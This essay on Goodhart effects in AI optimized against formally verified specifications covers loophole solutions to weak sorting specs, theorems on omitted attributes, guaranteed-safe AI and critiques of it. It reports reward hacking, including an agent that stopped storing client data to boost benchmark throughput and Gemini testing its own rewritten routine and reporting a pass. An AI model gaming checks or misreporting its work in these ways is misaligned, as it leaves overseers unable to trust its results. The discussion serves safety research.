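# Goodhart effects when AI systems are optimized against formally verified specifications

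## What a proof guarantees and what Goodhart's law says

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematics to prove that a program, plan or theorem meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what it has to do. The specification contains as much of the intended goal as its writers managed to express in symbols, and a proof cannot cover anything they left out.

For decades human experts did most of this work by hand, but researchers now give much of it to language models. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes the two main methods: sample many candidate proofs and keep one that passes the checker, or train the model with the checker's verdict as its reward. Both methods select for proofs that pass the check. In economics, a Goodhart effect occurs when people who cannot measure what they want optimize a measurable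 proxy instead, and the link between the proxy and the goal then weakens or even reverses. Optimizing against a specification may have the same effect.

### Specifications and verifiers

A program's specification consists of preconditions, postconditions and a model of the environment. A precondition must hold before the program runs ("the divisor is not zero"), and whoever calls the program has to secure it. A postcondition must hold when the program finishes. The model of the environment is everything the proof takes for granted about the world outside the code: how the machine does arithmetic, whether other programs can write to the same memory, what range a sensor's readings fall in. The claim that needs a proof then has this shape:

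*For every input x and every environment e: if Pre(x) and Env(e) hold, then Post(x, P(x, e)) holds,*

where P(x, e) is what the program P returns for x in e.

A verifier is a program that accepts an output only if it can check a proof that the output meets its specification. Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, turns code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Tan's example is a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n and must return n(n+1)/2. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass: after i passes, the running sum is i(i+1)/2. Dafny must prove that the invariant holds at the start, where i and the sum are both 0, and that each pass preserves it, which follows from i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2. It must also prove that when the loop stops at i = n, the invariant implies the postcondition, which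 is that the sum equals n(n+1)/2.

This is an argument by induction, so it covers both n = 3 and n = 3 billion, even though nobody ran the program on either. A test suite checks only a sample of inputs, whereas a verifier's acceptance covers every input that satisfies the preconditions, as long as the environment matches the model used in the proof.

Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people state and prove theorems, including theorems about programs. A small program called the kernel only checks finished proofs. The tools that find those proofs may be complex and full of bugs, but according to Lean's reference manual such bugs do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tools produce. For the same reason, the check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. But the manual's chapter on validating proofs distinguishes whether a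 theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

The claim above is an "if … then" claim, and such a claim is true whenever its "if" part is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth. So if the preconditions contradict each other, or the environment model describes a world that cannot exist, every program meets the specification.

An exercise in Dafny's official guide gives the reader a method that should return the absolute value of an integer x. Its postconditions are complete, but its body returns x + 1. The reader must find a precondition under which the method verifies. No integer works (x + 1 = −x only at x = −½), so the method passes only with a precondition that never holds. Dafny would still reject any verified program that tried to call the method, because the caller must prove the precondition, but someone who looks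 only at the verdict on the method itself sees a pass.

A specification can also be vacuous because it requires almost nothing. In the same guide, if the only postcondition for an absolute value method is that the result is at least 0, a method that always returns 0 passes verification.

### A sorting routine under four specifications

Sorting is a good example because everybody knows the intended goal, which is to take a list of numbers and return the same numbers in ascending order.

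Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in order, with no element larger than the next. A routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this specification. This is another case of vacuous truth, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order.

So the author adds that the output must have the same length as the input, which rules out the empty list. But the routine can still return all zeros for any input, such as [0, 0, 0] for [1, 1, 2].

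Next the author requires the output to contain the same set of values as the input, which rules out the zeros. But a set does not record how often a value occurs, so for [1, 1, 2] the routine may return [1, 2, 2], which is in order, has three elements and contains the values 1 and 2. This flaw is harder to notice than the others because the three requirements force the right answer on any list without repeated values. A tester who tries only such lists will never see a failure.

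Finally the author requires an ordered permutation: the same values, each as many times as in the input, in order. For a list of integers exactly one output qualifies, and the specification fixes the result. *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs* formulates the correctness of Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, in this way: *Modular Verification of Recursive Programs* (2009) takes an array that starts as a₀ and requires that it end up sorted and a permutation of a₀. (Lists of records are looser. If a company sorts its employees by age, two people of the same age may come out in either order unless the specification settles ties.)

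Weaker versions of the sorting specification appear in published work. *A Programmer-Centric Approach to Program Verification in ATS* (2012) presents one quicksort whose types guarantee only that the output has the same length as the input, and another whose types guarantee a sorted permutation. The program-verification contest reported in *VerifyThis 2019* (2020) set "the output is sorted" and "the output is a permutation of the input" as separate tasks. *Proving Properties of Sorting Programs* (De Angelis and Pettorossi, 2019) also treats the two as distinct, and considers arithmetic properties such as whether the elements have the same sum before and after sorting. A specification that required only the right order, length and sum would still accept [0, 0, 4] as the output for [1, 1, 2].

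Proving only a partial property is reasonable when the programmer is trying to write a correct sort, because the proof is easier and can still catch honest mistakes. A list of zeros is in order, but a programmer writing a quicksort in good faith would not return one in place of the input's elements.

Even the permutation specification does not limit running time. A routine that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds an ordered one satisfies it. With 20 distinct elements there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion a second the worst case takes some 77 years. Dafny's guide gives a milder example, a Fibonacci function that is mathematically correct but far too slow to compute with. The specification also does not limit memory or rule out timing leaks. Insertion sort makes n − 1 comparisons on a list already in order and n(n − 1)/2 on a reversed list of distinct values,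 so someone who can time the routine learns something about data that may be secret. An author can write requirements about time and secrecy too, but must first think of them and have a model of the machine detailed enough to express them.

### Three ways a verified program can fail

A verified program may do something bad for any of three reasons, so bad behavior does not by itself show that the proof was wrong.

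One is a specification gap, a difference between the specification and the intended goal. A gap allows loophole solutions, which meet the specification but fail the goal, such as the output [1, 2, 2]. The proof is valid and its assumptions are all true.

Another is a false assumption about the environment. Tan's summing loop is correct for whole numbers of any size. Suppose an engineer copies it by hand into a language with 32-bit integers. For n = 100,000 the answer should be 5,000,050,000, but even an unsigned 32-bit integer can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so the program returns a wrong answer. Similarly, a proof about sorting may assume that no other program writes to the list during the sort, when in fact one does.

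The remaining possibility is a soundness bug, an error in the verifier that makes it accept a false proof. The output then violates the specification itself, as when the verifier passes a routine that returns [2, 1, 1]. One defense is a second, independent verifier. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one for Lean that can verify all of mathlib, Lean's large mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official checker. The new verifier comes with a proof that parts of the kernel are correct.

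Lean's developers advise extra precautions for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Their strictest procedure builds the proof in isolation and compares the proven statement with one that a trusted person wrote beforehand. They say a user must still trust the logic, the kernel's code, the comparison tool and the isolation, and must trust that the person made no error in the statement. Better engineering of the checker can reduce all of these risks except an error in the statement, which is a specification gap.

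The run that went wrong usually shows which kind of failure occurred. If an assumption was false during the run, the fault is probably in the environment model. If the assumptions held but the output violates a postcondition, the verifier accepted something it should have rejected. If the assumptions held and the output meets every postcondition, the failure is a gap between the specification and what people want. The distinction between a false assumption and a gap is partly a convention, since the assumptions are part of the specification. A false assumption could therefore be classed as a kind of gap, and an optimizer can exploit it in much the same way, but fixing it requires a better description of the world rather than of what people want.

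### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply to guide policy. Each tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with incomes, and so with inflation, had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. That year, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it as a means of control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a central-banking blog, he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

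Others later reworded Goodhart's law. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version most people now quote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's original 1975 version is about regularities in data, while the popular version covers any measure. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The popular version applies easily to a specification, but the 1975 version applies less directly because nobody estimates a specification from data. There is still a relevant regularity. Among programs that people wrote to sort, those that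 pass a check on order and length presumably do sort, nearly always. That regularity depends on who or what writes the programs, so it may not hold when an optimizer produces them.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model how an applicant can manipulate a scoring formula such as a lender might use. The formula gives weight β to an attribute that the applicant can inflate by an amount a, at a cost of ca²/2, where c sets how expensive manipulation is. The applicant's best choice is a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c without changing the outcome the lender cares about. Doubling the weight on an attribute therefore quadruples the inflation of the score.

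### Two ways of optimizing against a check

Optimization pressure is the amount of search, training or selection applied to raise a score or pass a check. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law and argue that Goodhart effects matter more as optimization pressure on the proxy increases. In their simplest model of selection, every state whose proxy score reaches a threshold c is permissible. A verifier fits this model with two scores, 0 for rejected and 1 for accepted, and a threshold of 1. All accepted outputs score the same, so a lot depends on how the optimizer chooses among them.

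A search may return any candidate that passes the verifier. As an example of generating many proofs and keeping the first that works, Tan reports that Goedel-Prover, a language model that writes Lean proofs, tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate sorting routines passes and really sorts, and 1 in 1,000 passes through a loophole. The probability that the first accepted routine is a loophole solution is then 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or 1 in 11. If the draws are independent and the generator stays the same, drawing more candidates makes it more likely that something passes but doesn't change this probability. Reinforcement learning from a verifier, in which the model is rewarded for accepted outputs, does change the generator, so both rates can change during training, and not necessarily together.

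The optimizer may instead maximize a further score, such as speed or profit, among solutions that pass. The rarity of loopholes then gives little protection, because even one loophole among a million candidates wins if the search finds it and it scores higher than every solution that does the intended task. For example, the optimizer might seek the fastest routine that meets the specification requiring only sorted output of the same length as the input. Filling a list with n zeros takes n steps, while sorting by comparison needs on the order of n log n comparisons, which is slower on long lists. If the specification also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, the optimizer produces a fast sorting routine, though it may use a lot of memory or leak information through its timing.

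In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because the order in which a search tries candidates can act as an extra, unwritten score. A search that tries programs from shortest to longest and stops at the first accepted one in effect minimizes length. If the specification accepts both "return the empty list" and Quicksort, the search reaches "return the empty list" first because it is much shorter.

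## The case that a verified specification is one more proxy

Some researchers think a verified specification is one more proxy, more precise than most, which an optimizer can satisfy without doing what the specification's writers wanted. For example, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that its output be in order. That gap is obvious, but these researchers think nearly every specification of a real system has gaps too.

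Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give the fullest recent statement of this view. They describe software development as a loop in which a programmer or an AI agent revises a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements and a model of the environment. The requirements only approximate what people want, and the model only approximates the world, so two gaps remain even after a flawless proof. Their "requirement gap" is a specification gap, and their "model gap" is a false or missing assumption about the environment. They call it reward hacking when an optimizer selects a program because the program benefits from one of these gaps.

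### The argument step by step

The argument runs as follows.

1. A specification of a system that people will use in the world leaves out some of what those people care about. Unless the stated requirements happen to force the rest, the set of outputs that pass contains loophole solutions.
2. Passing is rarely all that anyone asks for. The optimizer also has a score to raise, such as speed or profit, and the score decides which of the passing outputs it returns.
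3. The score and the omitted properties draw on the same limited resources, so an output can often score higher by giving up some of an omitted property.
4. The optimizer therefore uses up the omitted properties. Since the specification doesn't mention them, the proof stays valid the whole time.

The case depends mostly on the claim that specifications leave things out. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people can usually judge a concrete behavior more easily than they can state the rule behind the judgment. People also find out what they want by watching a system run. A company may not realize that a human should approve large refunds until its software has processed its first four-figure one. A complete specification would also have to list every condition in the world that could matter, and that list would be another model of the world that someone has to check. Robin Young, a computer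 scientist at Cambridge, goes further and uses information theory to argue that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that if a team can do only a fixed amount of checking per tool, the share of an AI agent's behavior that the team checks shrinks toward zero as the number of tools grows. The agent can go wrong in how it combines tools, and 10 tools make 45 pairs, while 100 tools make 4,950. The result assumes that some constant fraction of the pairs interact in ways that matter.

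Recent verified software has had gaps in its specifications. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a language built for verification, and the prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations, the individual claims that a full proof has to establish. Some defects survived, including an encoder for post-quantum cryptography that was correct for only one set of parameters and a transposed key derivation that passed every obligation. The proofs were right, but nobody had specified the properties that failed.

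Language models also leave holes in the specifications they write. In one problem from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for this task, two numbers must have no common factor above 1. A model required only that they not both be even, so its specification accepts the pair (3, 6). *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that the verifier gives no warning in such cases.

These cases show that specifications can have holes, most of which look like honest mistakes. None of the cases shows an optimizer seeking out those holes, although Tan found that a model in training collected reward through weak specifications.

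Krentsel and colleagues describe one exception to the claim about omission. The entire intended goal for an 8-bit adder may be that inputs x and y give (x + y) mod 256. The specification covers all 65,536 pairs of inputs exactly, so no gap remains. But someone who also cares about the circuit's timing, power use or heat tolerance has to extend the specification, and each extension may have gaps of its own.

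### A design with 100 units of effort

In an invented example, an optimizer divides 100 units of effort among three properties of a payment program. It starts with 40 on making the ledger add up, 30 on speed, and 30 on preventing timing leaks. The specification requires only the 40 units on the ledger, but users also need at least 20 units of leak protection. The optimizer is scored on speed, so at each step it moves 5 units from leak protection to speed.

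| Step | Ledger (verified) | Speed (score) | Leak protection (omitted) | Proof | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 | valid | met |
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 25 | valid | met |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | valid | met |
| 3 | 40 | 45 | 15 | valid | fails |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 10 | valid | fails |
| 5 | 40 | 55 | 5 | valid | fails |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 0 | valid | fails |

The first two steps do no harm, because the design began with 10 more units of protection than it needed. At the third step, protection drops to 15 units and the design fails its intended goal. By the sixth, no protection is left. Speed has doubled by then and the design has passed verification at every step, so a manager who watches only the score and the verifier's verdict sees six improvements and no problems. A seventh step would have to take units from the ledger, and the verifier would reject it.

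Krentsel and colleagues report a similar case. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The benchmark produced its values by a predictable rule, so the agent's program could save only the rule's starting number and recompute each value when asked. The program passed every correctness test and raised throughput about sixfold, but it did so by no longer storing whatever clients gave it. The researchers admit that they hadn't thought to make this a requirement.

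A test suite accepted this program, but a formal verifier might not have. The usual formal specification of such a store requires a read to return the value last written under that name, whatever the value is. Recomputing the benchmark's values doesn't satisfy that requirement, so a verifier would have rejected the program unless the environment model also assumed that the values were predictable. The case is good evidence that optimizers sacrifice omitted properties to raise their score, but weaker evidence that verified specifications are as exploitable as tests.

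### If the optimizer only has to pass

The argument is much weaker when the search has no score to optimize beyond passing verification. In the payment program, the starting design already passes, so a search that only needs a pass can return it and stop, leaving the leak protection intact. The design with no protection would also pass, but the search would return it only if the generator happened to propose it first.

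Getting a design to pass can still use up resources that the intended goal needs. Suppose the program starts with 20 units on the ledger, 45 on speed and 35 on leak protection. The ledger needs 20 more units, and if the optimizer takes them all from leak protection, only 15 remain there and the intended goal fails. Human engineers also give things up to complete a proof. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, count the changes engineers make to software to facilitate proofs among the side effects of verification. But this loss is limited, because it stops as soon as the design passes.

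How much the concession matters depends on how often people want only a pass. A mathematician who wants a proof of a stated theorem may be satisfied with any proof, but someone who orders a database or a chip almost always wants it to be fast or cheap as well. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that removes locks from a program to improve its throughput. Locks stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, which could corrupt it. If the environment model leaves out the workload in which the two parts collide, the evaluator accepts the faster program. Krentsel and colleagues do not count a similar bug as reward hacking if it merely escapes detection, because the optimizer gained nothing from it.

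### A theorem about omitted attributes

Economists have long studied contracts that can't provide for every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare designing an AI system to writing such a contract, since both require translating a goal into something that can be implemented. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a formal model to work out when an incomplete objective does harm.

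In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). A person's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute has a floor bᵢ below which it can't fall. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow, or keeps raising it without limit.

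Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the final state would not have been the best one available.

The paper applies the model to a system that recommends content. The attributes are ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and a state is feasible if the squares of the four add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. In an example with invented starting values, these two begin at 1 each and the other two at 7 each. As the system raises revenue and engagement together and lets the others fall, utility climbs from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then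 declines. When diversity and well-being reach 0, revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and utility is about 14.1, lower than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

The loss here is modest, but a second theorem gives the conditions under which it can be arbitrarily large. The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any proxy that omits an attribute and any u, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that complete optimization pushes utility down to u or below. The condition is also necessary, because where it fails, a robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without such a guaranteed loss.

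### What survives when the objective is a constraint

A verifier's verdict doesn't fit this model, because the proxy has to be strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions. A design with 40 units on the ledger passes, and so does one with 41, so the robot has no reason to lower an unmentioned attribute to gain the extra unit. The proof of the first theorem fails at that point, so the theorem doesn't cover an optimizer that only has to pass.

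The original theorem applies again, almost unchanged, once there is a further score to optimize. Suppose a design meets the specification, and some attribute that appears in neither the specification nor the score is above its floor. Lowering that attribute by ε frees resources that can be used to raise the score. The verifier still accepts the design, as long as the specification sets no upper limit on whatever the score measures. So if the process converges, the omitted attribute ends at its floor, as in the original theorem. The second theorem carries over in the same way.

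The constraint does affect the attributes it mentions. If the payment program had started with 50 units on the ledger, the optimizer would cut that to 40 and stop there. If the specification also required 20 units of leak protection, the process would halt at the second step, with the intended goal still met. A constraint offers firm protection to someone who knows what to specify.

The assumption about shared resources matters just as much with a constraint as without one. In software it is often reasonable, since protection against timing leaks tends to slow a program down and spare copies of data take up memory. But some omitted properties don't compete for resources with the property being optimized. A sorting routine doesn't get faster by deleting the user's files, so pressure for speed doesn't favor deleting them. Other omitted properties may improve as a by-product. Wang and Huang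 note that effort on a measured dimension can also benefit a correlated unmeasured one, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it as long as the correlation is imperfect. And if an omitted property is still acceptable at its worst possible value, the optimizer can push it that far without doing any harm that matters.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimizes only its proxy. According to Wang and Huang, a model with some sense of what people want would behave better, but still not entirely as they want. They give the agent a fixed effort budget and use a number λ between 0 and 1 to measure how far the evaluation, rather than the person's real goal, drives its behavior. A dimension with true weight w and reward weight r has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluator measures it, and only (1 − λ)w if it doesn't. They prove that, with diminishing returns to effort, unmeasured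 dimensions get less effort than they should for any λ above 0.

Suppose there are two dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluator measures only one dimension, with r = 1, and λ is ½. The effective weights are then 1 for the measured dimension and ½ for the other. The best split of 100 units of effort for the person is 50 and 50, but the agent spends 80 on the measured dimension and 20 on the other.

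Like the theorem, this model applies only if there is a further score, because it assumes that every additional unit of measured quality is rewarded, and a verifier gives no reward beyond a pass. Wang and Huang also concede that their result does not hold when an evaluation covers every dimension, which they consider technically possible in formal verification but "unrealistic for general AI".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. One is to require the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that, with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Verification has a similar device, the frame condition, which lists what a program may change and forbids it to change anything else. But a frame condition protects only what the environment model represents. For example, one that covers the computer's memory does not stop a program from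 running slowly or leaking secrets through its timing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also say it is difficult to require a robot to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

The other way is to keep changing the proxy. An attribute's sensitivity is (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the utility gained per unit of resources the robot puts into that attribute. If the proxy covers the J most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes no resources, then any gain in the proxy near the starting state also raises utility. In the content example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive at first. All four attributes become equally sensitive when utility peaks at 20, which is when the robot should be stopped or given a new proxy. The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react. It also requires people to choose the right attributes each time, but Wang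 and Huang describe how, after a reward model is repaired, new forms of gaming tend to appear on dimensions nobody was monitoring.

### What critics of verification say

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing tool Hypothesis, made a related case in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification that describes what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. He considers each gap between adjacent levels a substantial difficulty for all formal methods. A proof closes only the gap between the specification and the implementation.

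He criticizes guaranteed safe AI, a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI system safe relative to both. He objects that someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people spent the time working out directly which threats worry them and why. He also discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to formally verify that their output is safe for humans. He thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Anyone who built such a machine today would have to verify something easier, perhaps that the output matches nothing on a list of known pathogens, which would be an ordinary proxy for safety.

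Hatfield-Dodds, who notes that he speaks only for himself, says he quite likes formal verification and thinks it belongs in a portfolio of approaches. He objects to overclaiming and to inaccuracy, but says little about optimization. An inaccurate world model is a problem even if nobody searches for its errors. To argue from the gaps he describes to a Goodhart effect, one has to add an optimizer and the score it optimizes.

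Andrew Dickson similarly argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have understood the practical limits of verification for decades, and that people should be extremely skeptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, calls his essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk the two most substantive critiques its author knew of.

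Some people who build verified software are also critics. In January 2026 Max von Hippel co-wrote a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, arguing that formal code can be sloppy. The authors agree that verification is a good use of AI, but they report that people very commonly make a proof trivial by accident because they define a concept wrongly. For example, someone might translate a Python program into Lean and prove that the translation preserves its meaning, but the proof can be basically useless if it assumes that the program always finishes.

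An AI system may also verify something other than what its user provided. Researchers gave an early version of Google's Gemini model a sorting routine with a deliberate flaw and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the routine correctly, ran the test on the new version and reported a pass. This case involved no proof, but the researchers expect the same from a model that finds a program too complex to verify and proves a simpler one correct instead. That proof would miss the bugs the user wanted to find, because they were in the parts the model simplified.

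The post also describes limits on closing the gap by specifying more. A proof about a C program may assume that the compiler and the chip work correctly. People writing the specification can describe those too, but the statement they prove then becomes much longer, and a person has to review it for errors just as they would have reviewed the code. Often the specification can instead leave the behavior of the compiler or the chip open, and the proof can show that the program works regardless, which is a stronger result. Sometimes, though, the desired property depends on specific hardware guarantees, and it can be extraordinarily hard to make sure that those are reasonable.

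Von Hippel and his co-authors still work on AI-generated software that comes with a proof of its security. They think progress depends mainly on better methods for eliciting specifications from people and checking them, along with hardened proof checkers and much stronger tools for finding proofs.

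## The case that machine-checked proof leaves less to exploit

Most people who favor verification accept that specifications have gaps. They claim that an optimizer has less to exploit when it must supply a proof than when it must pass tests or satisfy a judge, and that the remaining weaknesses are in the specification, which people can read and tighten. Some hope to make advanced AI systems safe this way, while others only want a better standard for AI-written code.

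### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

The more ambitious plan is guaranteed safe AI, the proposal that Hatfield-Dodds criticizes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing alone can't give enough confidence in a safety-critical AI system, because testers may miss serious failures that an adversary later finds. They want these systems to come with quantitative guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

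In their formal definition, a policy π chooses the system's actions from its past observations and actions. A world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. Ideally, the public would deliberate and set that range.

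Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
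| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated tool that searches for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. At level 8 the developers know how much of the state space they haven't yet covered, and at level 9 they have a sound bound on the probability of failure.

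When the world model can't predict something, such as a pedestrian's next move, it can list every possibility, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in each one. The model can also be slightly wrong. If it errs with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and 10,000 steps, that is about 99 percent. But the bound has to hold for the policy the optimizer picks, and an optimizer may favor policies for which the model is wrong.

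### Proof as a condition of running

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already made a more sweeping proposal to build hardware that runs only proof-carrying code. Such code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. To stop a terrorist group from using AI to make a virus, for example, Tegmark and Omohundro would have the design software, the data center's processors, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones each require a proof of safety before acting.

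In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. People write the specifications, with AI help to make sure they leave nothing out. This division of labor works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, whereas the checker for Metamath, a formal library of mathematics, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of its input. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AI system cannot prove a falsehood, however intelligent it becomes.

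They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. This reasoning gives no protection against harms that nobody has described. Even where a proof exists, it may be too long to find.

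### Coverage of every input

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 still has about a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests, since (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. An optimizer that learns which inputs the tests use can pass them all with a program that behaves arbitrarily on every other input. A valid proof covers every input the specification allows, so any loophole has to be in a property the specification omits or an assumption it gets wrong.

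David Dalrymple argued in a 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, that training feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI system to "reward hack", because the system must prove correctness for all cases, not only the test cases. The interview was published by ARIA, the British research funding agency where he was then running a verification program.

Coverage is probably the least disputed advantage of proof, but a proof covers only the environment as modeled. Amrollahi and colleagues mention that Java's standard binary search contained an overflow bug for nearly a decade. It computed a midpoint as (lo + hi)/2, and nobody tested it on large enough arrays. As with Tan's summing loop, a proof catches such a bug only if it models fixed-size integers.

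Some practical evidence comes from HACMS, a program run by DARPA, the American defense research agency. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Like optimizers, attackers search for any behavior the designers failed to rule out. However, these attackers were human and were trying to break in, which the designers had presumably written their specifications to prevent.

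### A check that stays the same

Human judges get tired, and a clever system may learn to persuade them. Tegmark and Omohundro emphasize that in an adversarial setting it is easy to manipulate people's beliefs and manufacture evidence, but not to make an invalid proof valid. A sound checker applies the same rules to every proof, no matter how many it has already checked or how capable the system that wrote the proof is.

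A fixed check also has the same faults throughout optimization. If a specification accepts a sorting routine that returns all zeros, it will accept that routine every time, whereas even a tired judge might notice something odd. This argument rules out checking that gets worse during optimization, but not flaws that were there from the start.

The world can change while the specification stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so they recommend monitoring the system as it runs for signs that the world model is wrong. If any appear, the system would hand over to a trustworthy backup, since simply switching off a controller can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless someone verifies it again. These precautions are sensible, but they matter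 because the proof may no longer apply.

### A specification people can read

Dalrymple and colleagues consider it a serious problem that reward functions learned from data are typically not interpretable. By contrast, regulators and outside observers can read a written specification and challenge it. Amrollahi and colleagues make a similar point about tests. A test suite expresses its designer's intention only through examples, whereas a formal specification has an unambiguous literal meaning, though readers may disagree about whether it captures the intention. If they find a loophole, they can add a requirement that rules it out, and the verifier will then reject every program that uses it.

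Specifications of single properties can be short. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote specifications for six bugs that the maintainers of open-source Python projects had already fixed, and the median specification was 28 lines long. One bug was in a function in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The function should generate derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, so it accepted [2, 1] as a derangement of itself. The specification requires any accepted candidate to differ from the original list in every position.

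A filter that rejects every candidate also satisfies this specification. The researchers say they left this gap deliberately, because they only wanted the specification to catch the one bug. The gap is easy to see in a specification this short, and easy to close by also requiring the filter to accept every derangement. But an optimizer searching for the fastest filter that passes would have found it immediately.

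Short specifications can also depend on long definitions. "The system never harms anyone" is one line, but a reviewer would have to check the definitions of harm and causation and the model that predicts what each action does. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many facts about the world in complicated ways. So a short, readable specification helps a lot with a property like memory safety but much less with one like harmlessness.

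### Forbidding more than necessary

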